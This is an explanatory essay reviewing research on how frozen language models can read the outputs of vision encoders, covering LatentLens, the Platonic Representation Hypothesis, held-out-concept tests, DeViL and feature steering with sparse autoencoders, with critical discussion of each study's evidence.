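Krojer and colleagues paired each of three frozen language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with each of three frozen encoders: CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on images with text, and DINOv2, which was not. For each of the nine pairs, they trained a three-layer translator on detailed captions averaging 167 words. They also examined six ready-made vision-language models, including LLaVA and Qwen2-VL.

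For every model and layer, they drew 100 image patches. A patch counted as interpretable if an OpenAI model judged any of the five best words to be related to the picture. Averaged over all 15 models, 68% of patches were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens. The ready-made models ranged from 86% for a small Molmo model to about a third for two of the larger ones.

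DINOv2 did not lag behind the encoders trained with language. The table shows four of the nine pairs, with the percentages averaged over layers.

| Language model and encoder | Interpretable with LogitLens | Interpretable with LatentLens | Caption score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 77.4% | 4.46 |
| LLaMA3 and SigLIP | 7.1% | 62.3% | 6.95 |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8% | 74.3% | 6.77 |
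| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3% | 72.3% | 6.60 |

With only 100 patches per layer, differences of a few points between models mean little, but the jump from 7.2% to 77.4% for DINOv2 is far too large to be explained by the small sample. In one randomly chosen example from this pair, at layer 24, LatentLens returned words from phrases about a tan blazer, a grey coat and an off-white ski jacket, while LogitLens returned "classpath", a programming term, and two strings that could not be displayed.

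The ranking is different for caption quality. A second automatic judge scored the captions from 1 to 10 for accuracy, detail and freedom from invented content. Captions from the three DINOv2 models averaged 4.4, compared with 6.8 for the six models with CLIP or SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues think the likely cause is DINOv2's lack of language training. They also note that caption quality does not match interpretability. LLaMA3 has more interpretable patches with DINOv2 than with SigLIP, but its captions are much worse with DINOv2.

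This limits what the 77.4% can mean. A patch counts as interpretable if one of its words is "white" or "building", but a good caption has to describe the kind of building and what is happening in front of it. For pictures of printed text, the closest matches with CLIP and OLMo were the printed words themselves, whereas with DINOv2 they were generic words such as "screenshot". "Screenshot" can be correct, and it fits the finding by Gjølbye and colleagues that DINOv2 learned almost nothing about the meaning of printed words, but the score treats it the same as a reading that names the exact word.

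### How easy is it to count as interpretable?

The judge saw five words and the picture, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, but not the vector. It could therefore assess only whether the words were accurate, and couldn't detect a word that the translator had supplied by association. Krojer and colleagues compared 1,020 of the judge's verdicts with their own and found agreement in 84.4% of cases (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The judge is a reasonable substitute for a person looking at the same words, but a person couldn't detect such a word either.

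The criteria were also generous. One suitable word out of five was enough. Besides "concrete" words, which name something visible in the region itself, the judge was told to accept "abstract" words, which included anything related to the region or the whole image, and "global" words, which name things elsewhere in the picture. One reason to accept global words is that DINOv2 mixes information between patches, so the vector of one patch may well encode something about another. But the more of the picture a word may refer to, the more likely it is to fit by luck. Between 65% and 75% of the readings were concrete. The most common concrete words were "black", "white", "gray" and "brown", and the most common abstract ones were "foreground" and "background".

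LatentLens has another advantage over the older methods because its reference phrases describe photographs, so any word it returns is one that somebody used for something visible. EmbeddingLens and LogitLens choose from the language model's full vocabulary, which includes word fragments and pieces of code. Some of the gap between 68% and the two lower figures must come from this difference. Restricting the older methods to words that occur in Visual Genome would show how much.

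Krojer and colleagues don't report how often the judge would find a match by chance, which they could have measured by giving it words from one patch with a different picture. Two of their other experiments give a rough idea. In one, about 12% of patches counted as interpretable after only 100 training steps, when the translator for OLMo and CLIP had barely begun to learn. In the other, they trained the translator to make OLMo answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object was. The share of interpretable patches dropped from 72% to 38%, and the words that still passed were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". None were among the words the caption-trained translator had produced for the same patches.

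The 38% is more worrying because a small set of general words can pass the judge for more than a third of patches. It isn't a true chance level, since "upper" may be a correct reading from a translator trained on positions. Even if the chance level is somewhere between 12% and 38%, a substantial part of the 72% would still depend on the particular patch. Shrinking the reference collection also suggests an easy test. With a thousandth of the stored vectors, about 2,500 per layer, 58% of patches still counted as interpretable.

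The words also depend on the translator. When Krojer and colleagues retrained it for OLMo and CLIP with a different random seed, the share of interpretable patches hardly changed, but on average only 2.5 of the five closest tokens for a patch stayed the same. Some of the replacements are probably synonyms, since the matches for one patch included "building", "facade" and "mansion". Even so, a single word from one translator is weak evidence of what an encoder has learned.

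Unlike captioning, LatentLens generates no text, so GPT-like sentence continuation can't add a tree to a picture of a squirrel. But the associations that the translator learned from captions remain, and they seem to matter a great deal, given how the words changed when the training task changed from writing captions to judging positions.

Krojer and colleagues did not establish whether the language model uses the content that LatentLens finds. When a reviewer asked how they knew that the readings influence the model's behaviour, they replied, in a published response, "The short answer is: we don't." They had tried setting either interpretable or uninterpretable patch vectors to zero to see which mattered more for captions, but some language models behaved strangely and they considered the results too preliminary to report. Yet in the lay summary of *LatentLens*, they write that their hypothesis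 that a language model can only make sense of images by translating them into meaningful words "proved correct". Their results support the resemblance between image vectors and word vectors, but don't show that this resemblance is how the model makes sense of images, let alone that it is the only way.

### Where the translation happens

LatentLens can compare a visual vector with text vectors from any layer of the language model. A patch vector that has just left the translator tends to resemble text vectors from the middle layers more than those from the first layers. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the nearest neighbours of vectors at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual vector was taken from. Krojer and colleagues did not expect this pattern, which they call the Mid-Layer Leap, and they also found it in all six ready-made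 models.

They attribute this to patches being more fully processed than words when they enter the language model. A word enters as an embedding without context, and the first layers have to compute its meaning in the sentence. The encoder has already related each patch to the rest of the picture, so the frozen language models change its vector little. The cosine similarity between a visual vector and its initial value often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers, while for words it often falls below 0.4 by layer 4.

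The length of the visual vectors may partly explain this stability. They were longer than text vectors in all nine models, often ten to a hundred times longer, and DINOv2's were the longest. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, and an addition that would turn a short vector hardly turns a very long one. The small change may therefore reflect how long the translator makes its vectors, as well as how little further processing their content needs.

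The Mid-Layer Leap could reconcile the two studies. Schwettmann and colleagues compared the soft prompt with input embeddings, a method that Krojer and colleagues found misses much of what LatentLens detects. Its results also depend heavily on the language model. At the input, it finds words for 40% to 60% of patches in OLMo but fewer than 20% in Qwen2. GPT-J may be a model in which it finds none. In that case, the linear map could already have moved BEIT's vectors into a part of the space that GPT-J normally uses for the meaning of words in context, and the comparison with input embeddings would not have detected it.

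The position of the multimodal neurons, in layers 5 to 10, fits this account. Neurons there normally receive text that several layers have already processed. If image vectors arrive in a similar form and change little on the way, they should start to activate neurons in these layers that favour related words. "Translation" would then cover two steps, in which the translator puts the visual content into a form that resembles contextual meaning and GPT-J's neurons turn that form into a preference for particular output words.

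The low LogitLens scores for LLaMA3 with DINOv2 suggest that this second step doesn't have to turn the patch's vector into a word. On average across layers, LogitLens matched only 7.2% of patch vectors to a suitable output word, yet LLaMA3 wrote captions that were at least partly correct. Presumably, attention carries the visual content to the positions where LLaMA3 writes the caption, and the model converts it into words there.

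Another study provides some evidence that visual content is already usable at the input. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), Yingqi Fan, Junlong Tong and colleagues, who are not the Web-DINO group, examined several multimodal language models. They found that about 60% of the visual vectors carried meaningful information, including objects, colours and printed text, before the language model had processed them. The rest could be removed without hurting performance. Removing vectors tests their effect on what the model can do, which the LatentLens judge does not measure.

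No one has yet shown that the reconciliation holds for BEIT and GPT-J. Krojer and colleagues used newer language models, much longer captions and a three-layer translator. Replacing the translator with a linear map made almost no difference to interpretability, but they tried this only with OLMo and CLIP. Applying LatentLens to the original LiMBeR model would test the reconciliation directly. If BEIT's translated vectors also resembled GPT-J's middle-layer text, and resembled it more than a random encoder's vectors did, that would suggest the linear map does more of the translation than Schwettmann and colleagues concluded.

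## Why would a model of text and a model of images fit together at all?

There are two ways to explain why GPT-J could write partly correct captions from BEIT's vectors with only a linear map between them. One is that images and text share structure. Horses resemble zebras more than they resemble buses, both in photographs and in what people write about them. If separately trained models arrange concepts alike for this reason, the linear map only has to line up the two arrangements.

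The other explanation is that the translator learns a dictionary from the captions, storing which words go with which kinds of picture. It can do this whether or not the two models have anything in common. A dictionary has no entry for a feature that captions never mention, whereas shared structure might make that feature readable.

### How much can a linear map memorise?

For each concept, let $v_i$ be the average of an encoder's vectors over many pictures of that concept, and let $w_i$ be a vector that makes the language model write the concept's name. A linear translator then needs a matrix $W$ with $W v_i = w_i$ for every concept.

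If the image vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, such a matrix exists for any choice of $w_i$. The larger BEIT's vectors have 1,024 numbers each, so at most 1,024 of them can be independent. A linear map can therefore fit about a thousand names exactly, even if the names are shuffled so that horses are called umbrellas. COCO has 80 object types and the standard ImageNet list has 1,000 classes, so a translator could in principle name them all without any shared structure.

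Beyond 1,024 concepts, every further image vector is a weighted sum of the earlier ones, $v_N = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Linearity then fixes the output:

$$W v_N = \sum_i a_i\, W v_i = \sum_i a_i\, w_i.$$

If an image encoder's vector for a zebra is the sum of its vectors for a horse and for stripes, a linear translator that has learned "horse" and "stripes" must output the sum of their translations for a zebra. That output will mean "zebra" only if the language model's vectors for "horse" and "stripes" also add up to its vector for "zebra". *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, an exact linear map from image vectors to text vectors exists if and only if every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the text vectors.

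Real translators fit millions of captions approximately, and many different soft prompts can lead to the same word, so 1,024 is not a sharp limit. But the argument still explains why we can't tell from good captions which of the two explanations is right. New photographs of a familiar concept don't help either, because the encoder places them near the old ones. The informative test uses a concept that never appeared in the captions the translator was trained on.

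A translator can learn arbitrary pairings of pictures and names. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) trained a translator between DINOv2 and small text-based Qwen3 models, keeping everything else frozen, to answer questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" In one experiment they swapped the names of whole categories, so that pictures of birds had the names of school supplies and vice versa. On new photographs, the average F1 score was 95.2 out of 100 with the swapped names and 93.8 with the correct ones. This translator was nonlinear, though, and could memorise more than a matrix could.

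### Do the two kinds of model arrange things alike?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the best-known version of the idea of shared structure. It predicts that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge towards a common model of the world, whether the data is text, images or something else.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, explain and re-examine the measure behind it. Take $n$ images with captions. For image $i$, find the $k$ images whose representations are closest to its own in the vision model, and for its caption find the $k$ closest captions in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common,

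$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}^{\text{image}}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k},$$

averaged over all $i$. This requires no translator, because each model only has to rank its own vectors.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and ten neighbours. In this setting, Koepke and colleagues measured a score of 0.135 for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a text-only model with three billion parameters. This means the two models agree on an average of 1.35 of the ten neighbours, which is modest but well above the 0.1 or so expected by chance. Huh and colleagues also found that agreement rises with the language model's ability.

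Other studies from the same period also suggest this. As Koepke and colleagues summarise them, Maniparambil and colleagues found high semantic similarity between image and text encoders that nobody had trained to match, and Li and colleagues studied alignment at the level of shared categories. Schnaus and colleagues even matched images with words without any paired examples. This can work if the distances among the image categories resemble the distances among the words, because one can then search for the pairing that makes the distances agree. But Schnaus and colleagues used collections of about 100 classes, and Koepke and colleagues say that results of this kind don't extend to realistic data.

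Their main objection is that the measure captures only coarse structure. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both models choose it. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single neighbour. Two vision models or two language models compared with each other still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size.

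Short captions might weaken the match between the models, because captions that omit the pose can't show that two pictures share it. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. They correlated the distances between all pairs of pictures in the vision model with the distances between the corresponding captions in the language model. Longer captions raised the correlation, but it stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, when it was still only 51% to 58% of the correlation between two vision models. On a measure dominated by the few directions in which the vectors vary most, the agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of that between vision models.

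They found that with long captions, the correlation for pictures from the same ImageNet class reached 77% to 85% of the vision models' level, which is higher than for all pictures together. So the two kinds of model agree to a fair extent on which dogs of one breed look alike. This doesn't fit a simple division into coarse structure that the models share and detail that they don't.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models, when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, no longer follow the rising trend that Huh and colleagues reported. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply that this depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and neighbour agreement with DINOv3 was 0.46 on the noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, a collection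 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. However, Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their results support the trend for coarse agreement but don't address the objection about detail.

On carefully written captions, DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored above 0.3 with language models adapted for comparing texts. That is higher than the score between CLIP's own image and text halves, but well below the roughly 0.5 between two models of the same kind. On the Wikipedia pairs, about 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions accounted for most of the agreement.

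Theory also gives a reason to expect only partial agreement. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), Balestriero and LeCun prove that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the two kinds of data show the same world and training uses pairs of examples that relate the same states of that world. They argue that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to reach this alignment. Their text encoder, with 109 million parameters, aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size.

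These scores don't determine what a translator can do. A matrix can shrink directions that only the vision model uses, such as those for lighting, bringing together vectors that weren't neighbours before. And a high score doesn't guarantee that the output will be the right word.

### Leaving a concept out of the captions

Gideoni and colleagues removed concepts such as pizza and umbrella from the image-text data used to connect an image encoder to a language model. The encoder could already recognise these concepts, and the language model could already use the words for them. If the two models share enough structure, the connected system should still name a pizza. The researchers tested this system on about 100 images per concept and compared it with one trained on the full data.

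| System | Concept left out | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 writes a caption | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT-2's vectors are matched to the image (1,000 texts) | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) describes the image | 21.5% | 87.3% |

Both the encoder and the language model stayed frozen in the two GPT-2 systems, but small added layers let LLaVA's language model adapt, so its higher score may not come from the translator alone. All the encoders were ImageNet classifiers trained on class labels that included the held-out concepts, so they separated pizzas from other things. The failure therefore can't be due to missing information in the encoder.

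LLaVA's failures included describing one pizza as a large, round pie with a crust and a filling, and an umbrella as a colourful kite. The scoring rule counts both as misses because neither answer contains the object's name, though the description of the pizza is largely accurate. Shared structure could produce such answers, but so could a dictionary that returns the entry for the most similar picture it contains.

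Gideoni and colleagues go further and argue that no linear map between the two kinds of representation can exist. They tested 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models ranked the right answer among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45% of the time. By their theorem, though, a map from images to text only needs the relations among image vectors to hold in text, so a relation found only in text is an obstacle to mapping text to images. The held-out concepts are stronger evidence that captioning systems rely on their dictionary.

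Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024) got a much more positive result in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, using DINOv2, an image encoder trained without language. They trained a linear map from a frozen language model's vectors into DINOv2's space on some classes of animals, birds, aircraft and everyday objects, then tested it on other classes. To classify an image, the system chose the class whose mapped text vector was most similar to the image's vector. The best language model, Gemma-2, scored 42.8% on the new classes when given only their names, and 45.0% when given encyclopedia-style descriptions written by another language model.

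As a control, they replaced the text vectors with one-hot codes, which give every class its own coordinate and make all classes equally different from one another, so the map could only act as a dictionary. It could still learn the training classes, but it scored 4.5% on new ones, close to random guessing. The other 40 points must therefore come from relations among the text vectors that also hold in DINOv2's space. Some of these may be easy to find, since bird names often mention colours.

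The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Ruthardt's system apparently had to choose only among the new classes, because random guessing would have scored far below 4.5% if the trained classes had also been options. In the matching test by Gideoni and colleagues, the held-out concept competed with all the concepts the system had trained on. Shared structure may put an unfamiliar concept in roughly the right area. That would be enough to distinguish it from other unfamiliar concepts, but a nearby trained concept would still fit better. A model that writes captions always has trained concepts to choose from, so it will rarely produce an untrained name even when the area is right.

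In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested more directly how precise the shared structure is. For each word, they computed the direction inside a language model that most increases its tendency to write that word, and they did the same for each class in 19 ImageNet classifiers. Using fewer than 600 class names, they fitted a rotation from the language model's directions to the classifier's and tested it on 120 other classes. Adding a rotated direction to an image's vectors raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold relative to the average of the others, while the effect was almost zero with shuffled names.

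That is only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, measured on a logarithmic scale. Two thirds of the rise also went to sibling categories in WordNet, so the direction for one kind of dog mostly promoted dogs in general. The intended class rose more than all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The method found no such match for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which scored below a baseline with random layers. Their ordinary representations do, however, align with language models. Murphy and Brostow suggest that a vision model needs training towards meaningful outputs, such as class labels, before its directions match. The result is therefore not evidence about language-free encoders.

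### When the missing word is a broader category

Xu and colleagues trained their translator on pictures paired with 1,216 specific names, such as "crow" and "parrot", but never with "bird" or any of 52 other broader category words. The system could still identify whether a new picture showed a bird at better than chance accuracy. It did about as well with DINOv2 as with the language-trained SigLIP, but its accuracy fell close to chance when the language model had random weights.

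Xu and colleagues tested whether the translator simply supplies the name "crow" and the language model adds that crows are birds. They did this by shuffling the names. When they paired "crow" with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus, the system learned the names but performed at chance on the broader categories. When they shuffled names only within a category, pairing "crow" with penguins, it performed almost as well as with the correct names. The language model therefore doesn't simply infer the category from each name.

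But pictures of birds don't have to resemble the idea of a bird in text. In the experiment that swapped birds with school supplies, the score on the broader categories was 51.5, compared with 57.5 for the right names and 34.7 by chance. The difference between the swapped and right names was not statistically significant, although with only five pairs of categories the test could have missed a moderate effect. The system seems to need the members of a category to look alike. The translator then gives them similar soft prompts, and the language model can treat them as a group. This is a weak form of shared structure, in which the same things form groups in both models but the groups may be arranged differently.

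### Visual knowledge learned from text

Text-only models encode a lot of information about how things look. Ruthardt and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which language models wrote code that drew common objects and scenes from simple shapes. In Ruthardt and colleagues' own tests, language models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, also tended to score higher on new image classes (the correlation was 0.77). Better language models seem to represent more of the relations that are also visible in pictures, though bigger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

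Some of this knowledge is about relations more than individual things. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick studied how GPT-3 handles colours, directions and spatial relations described entirely in text. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-3 could work out which way was south in a rotated world after learning some of the other directions. It must have represented how the directions relate to each other, since their usual positions no longer applied.

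Such knowledge helps to read an encoder's vectors only if they contain matching relations and the translator preserves them. Xu and colleagues wanted to test whether a system that had learned "below" from pictures could understand "above", but they had to give up because the system couldn't learn to judge positions. For spatial relations, then, what the language model knows from text may not be the limiting factor.

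### Why useful layers aren't evidence of understanding

In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (2023), Pang, Xie and colleagues took a single layer from LLaMA, a text-only language model, and placed it unchanged on top of a vision network. The extra layer raised one network's ImageNet accuracy from 80.6% to 81.7% and improved others by similar or smaller amounts. This improvement does not by itself show that LLaMA already understands visual features.

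But in the ImageNet experiment, Pang and colleagues trained the vision network from scratch, together with one linear layer before the frozen LLaMA layer and another after it, so all these parts could adapt to whatever the frozen layer computes. The output went to an image classifier and did not have to be turned into words. They point out that the first linear layer need not map the image into the space of language. They also removed LLaMA's information about word order and the rule that each position can use only earlier positions, both of which matter for reading text.

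The same method slightly improved predictions of where vehicles will move, a task that involves no words and has little to do with their meanings. Pang and colleagues suggest that the frozen layer picks out informative parts of the input and amplifies them. Such a general operation could help a network even if the language model has no way to describe the network's features.

### Which content could shared structure make readable?

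The two models are most likely to match on broad categories and on properties that tend to occur together both in the world and in text. If the encoder groups an unfamiliar animal with other animals, the language model can place it near them too, and it may describe the animal as "striped" or "four-legged" if the translator has learned these properties from other animals. The description of a pizza as a round pie is about what we should expect when the captions didn't include the word "pizza".

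Exact names are much less likely to carry over. A pizza's appearance doesn't determine that English speakers call it "pizza". The language model would have to infer the word from how pizza relates to other concepts, and the experiments suggest that these relations are usually too imprecise to identify one word. Differences among very similar pictures, such as the pose of a car, are also unlikely to carry over, because vision models and language models often rank them differently.

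Other content is missing from the text. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of a picture filled with a single shade of green and captioned "green". Training on such captions doesn't reward a translator for preserving the shade, and even a larger translator can't recover it from the captions. Conversely, text contains facts that photographs rarely show, such as which country a city belongs to. If a description includes such a fact, the translator probably learned it from captions or the language model supplied it.

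## Can the method describe a single feature, or one that has no name?

Most of the experiments so far gave the language model a whole image and judged its caption. To find out what an encoder has learned, researchers need descriptions of smaller things, such as the vector at one location, a single neuron, or one direction in the space of vectors. A translator that produces good captions can fail on these because it was not trained on them.

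Suppose the vector for an image patch is a sum of features,

$$z = \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the patch activates it. In a photograph many features are active at once. To describe one of them, we have to give the translator $d_i$ without the others, and no photograph produces such a vector. A linear translator $W$ still treats the feature consistently, since $Wz = \sum_i a_i W d_i$ and each feature makes its own contribution to the soft prompt. But the language model isn't linear, so the words it writes for the whole sum don't divide into words for each part.

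Averaging makes the mismatch worse. Some translators are trained on one vector per image, the mean over all locations. If the encoder has a 7 by 7 grid, a feature active at only one location has 1/49 of its original strength in the mean. A translator trained on these averages then has to interpret the vector of a single location, where the feature is at full strength.

### Training a translator for parts of an image

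*DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) addressed this mismatch by changing the training. The system translates vectors from several layers of an encoder. For each layer, it averages the vectors over all locations, and a linear map brings the averages to a common size. A 12-layer transformer (the type of network used in most language models) then processes them together with ten learned vectors. Its outputs for these ten vectors form the soft prompt for OPT-125M, a small frozen language model from Meta. The encoder is frozen too, and the translator trains on the captions of CC3M.

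During training, DeViL drops each location and each layer with a 50% chance. It drops locations before averaging, so that the translator also trains on averages over parts of an image. It drops whole layers so that the translator sometimes has to write the caption from just one. After training, one can give the translator the vector of a single location in a single layer.

Dani and colleagues tested the effect on CC3M images with a CLIP encoder. The table gives the CIDEr scores.

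| Dropped during training | Score from the last layer alone | Score from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 | 82.6 |
| Layers | 73.7 | 83.3 |
| Layers and locations | 75.9 | 86.3 |

The encoder was the same in every row, so missing information in its last layer can't explain the 4.7. The translator had never received one layer without the others. A poor description of an isolated feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature has no describable content.

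Dropping layers accounts for nearly all of the improvement. But the captions in this test still described whole images, so the 75.9 doesn't measure DeViL's accuracy for a single location. Dani and colleagues had no human descriptions of single locations to compare with, so they cut squares of different sizes from the centre of each image and used CLIP to find the one that best matched DeViL's description of the central vector. Descriptions from an early layer mostly matched squares 64 pixels wide, and those from the last layer mostly matched the full image. We would expect this if early layers encode smaller areas, but the CLIP model used to score the matches was also the encoder under study.

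DeViL also computes how probable a chosen word is at each location and maps the result onto the image. For the last layer of a ResNet, Grad-CAM, a standard method that uses the classifier's gradients, was better at finding the pixels that the classification depended on. When pixels were added in order of importance, the average probability of the class was 0.70 with DeViL's maps and 0.76 with Grad-CAM's. For an early layer, DeViL did better, with 0.64 against 0.59.

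The descriptions also change with depth. For a school bus, CLIP's last layer gave "bus", a middle layer "yellow" and an early one "square". Over many images, the caption score fell from 71.2 for the last layer of CLIP's ResNet to 34.6 for an early one, and the vocabulary shrank from 5,228 words to 3,374. Dani and colleagues interpret this as a shift from objects to simple properties, but a translator that works poorly on early layers would also produce lower scores and fewer words. Some sentences also contain information that no local image vector could contain, such as "the most popular motorcycle in the world".

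None of the encoders was language-free. With all layers, DeViL scored 65.7 for a ResNet trained on ImageNet labels, 78.4 for CLIP's ResNet and 86.3 for CLIP's transformer. The encoders ranked in the same order in the LiMBeR experiments, which used different test images. These results don't show how DeViL would do with BEIT, whose vectors separate categories less well.

### Neurons described from pictures

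DeViL's result on individual neurons comes from a different procedure, which uses MILANNOTATIONS, a collection of more than 50,000 human descriptions of neurons in vision networks. For each neuron, people saw the 15 images that activated it most, with everything outside the active regions hidden, and wrote down what the visible regions had in common.

Dani and colleagues trained DeViL on these descriptions and compared its descriptions of other neurons with what people had written about them. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, DeViL averaged 0.382 over 13 tests. The captioning system ClipCap averaged 0.381, and MILAN, the system developed with the dataset, averaged 0.362. DeViL led ClipCap by more on CIDEr, 33.7 to 25.1.

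But DeViL's input was the 15 masked images, which a separate encoder turned into vectors that DeViL then averaged. The neuron only determined which images and regions were used. The result therefore shows that a frozen language model with a trained translator can summarise what a set of image regions has in common, but not that it can interpret a neuron's own direction. If people would overlook what the regions share, training on their descriptions also teaches DeViL to leave it out.

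### Switching on one feature in a blank image

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) put the feature itself into the encoder. They first trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits a representation into many candidate features, on a middle layer of the vision encoder in Google's Gemma 3. The SAE had 8,192 features, each with a direction $d_i$, and used at most 25 of them for any image patch.

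They then gave the encoder a plain white image and added the direction of one feature to the vector $h_j$ at every position $j$ in that layer,

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha\, d_i,$$

with the strength $\alpha$ chosen on 500 test features. The remaining layers of the encoder processed the altered vectors as usual. The language model received the result, along with a request to describe the highlighted element in one sentence. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. Since the image is blank, any visual content specific to the feature has to come from the added direction.

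For comparison, they showed the language model the five images that most activated the feature, with the active regions marked. They also combined the two methods by showing these images and adding the direction to the images' vectors.

An image generator drew pictures from each description, and the description was scored by how strongly those pictures activated the feature. The table gives the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph does, so 0.5 is chance.

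| What the language model receives | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image and the feature's direction | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Five marked images | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Five marked images and the feature's direction | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

The blank-image descriptions are clearly better than chance but worse than those based on pictures. Adding the direction to the pictures helps in all three cases, so it contributes something the language model doesn't get from the pictures alone.

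Ferrando and colleagues also steered with wrong directions, a control that most of the captioning studies lack. On 1,000 features, the right direction scored 0.691, random directions of the same length scored 0.439, and the directions of other features scored 0.448. The descriptions therefore depend on the particular direction. The gap is smaller on a different measure, the overlap between the active region and the region that fits the description. The right direction scored 0.204 and random directions 0.149, so nearly three quarters of that score can be reached without any information about the feature.

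Steering also avoids an error that pictures can cause. A feature for thin branches may be most active in photographs of birds, and a language model shown those photographs may describe the bird instead of the branches. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features on which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. When a heatmap marked the active regions, more than 40% of the picture-based descriptions named an animal where steering had described a background. When they hid the rest of the picture, the share fell below 8%. Because these features were selected for their difference in scores, the rates don't apply to features in general.

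Larger language models gave better descriptions, with scores rising at each step from the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters to those with 12 and 27 billion. But given the blank image with no feature added, the two smaller models correctly described an empty white space, while the largest described a stylised bird in flight. A larger model may be better at finding words for an odd vector, but it can also produce a detailed description when there is nothing to describe.

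These results are not evidence about encoders and language models that were trained separately. Gemma 3's encoder is a version of SigLIP, which was trained with language. Google kept the encoder frozen while training the language model, but the language model learned to use the encoder's vectors. InternVL3's encoder and language model were trained together. Ferrando and colleagues did not test an encoder trained without language or a language model trained only on text.

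The same intervention would be easy in LiMBeR. Adding $\alpha d_i$ to BEIT's final vectors would make the linear map shift every soft-prompt vector by the same amount, $\alpha W d_i$. GPT-J would then receive 196 nearly identical vectors, which is far from anything the map produced in training. Experience with DeViL suggests that the translator would need training on such inputs before we could learn much from a failure.

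### How many features have a clear meaning?

A feature can only be described well if it has a describable meaning, and not every direction an SAE finds has one. Ferrando and colleagues chose the best of the three descriptions for each feature, then discarded those that scored below fixed thresholds. About 5,000 (65%) of the 7,690 features that were ever active remained. The thresholds were a practical choice, though, and most of the chosen descriptions relied on pictures.

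In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) studied the question for DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. They trained three types of SAE on each encoder's patch vectors, using three image collections. For the 200 most active features in each of the 27 combinations, they had a language model infer a description from captions of image regions, then tested how well it could predict the feature's activation on other images.

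The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one of the combinations reduced the correlation from 0.35 to about zero, so the descriptions contain real information. DINOv2's features scored between 0.06 and 0.43, and neither DINOv2 nor SigLIP scored consistently higher. Training an encoder without language doesn't seem to make its features harder to describe, at least when the descriptions come from pictures.

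The type of SAE mattered more than the encoder. On DINOv2 and a subset of ImageNet, the average score was 0.08 for one type, 0.28 for another and 0.43 for the third. DINOv2 therefore has no single number of meaningful features, because each SAE divides the same vectors differently. The lowest-scoring type keeps the most strongly activated features and sets the rest to zero, as Ferrando's SAE does. But it kept 20% of its 12,288 features active, while Ferrando's keeps 25 per patch, so its poor result may not apply to Ferrando's SAE.

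Depending on the combination, 36% to 81% of the features had a statistically significant correlation, but a significant correlation doesn't show that a feature has a clear meaning. Each test used 160 image regions, enough for a correlation of about 0.16 to be significant even though it explains less than 3% of the variation. In one combination, 43% of the correlations were significant but the median was almost zero, so some of the significant ones were probably negative.

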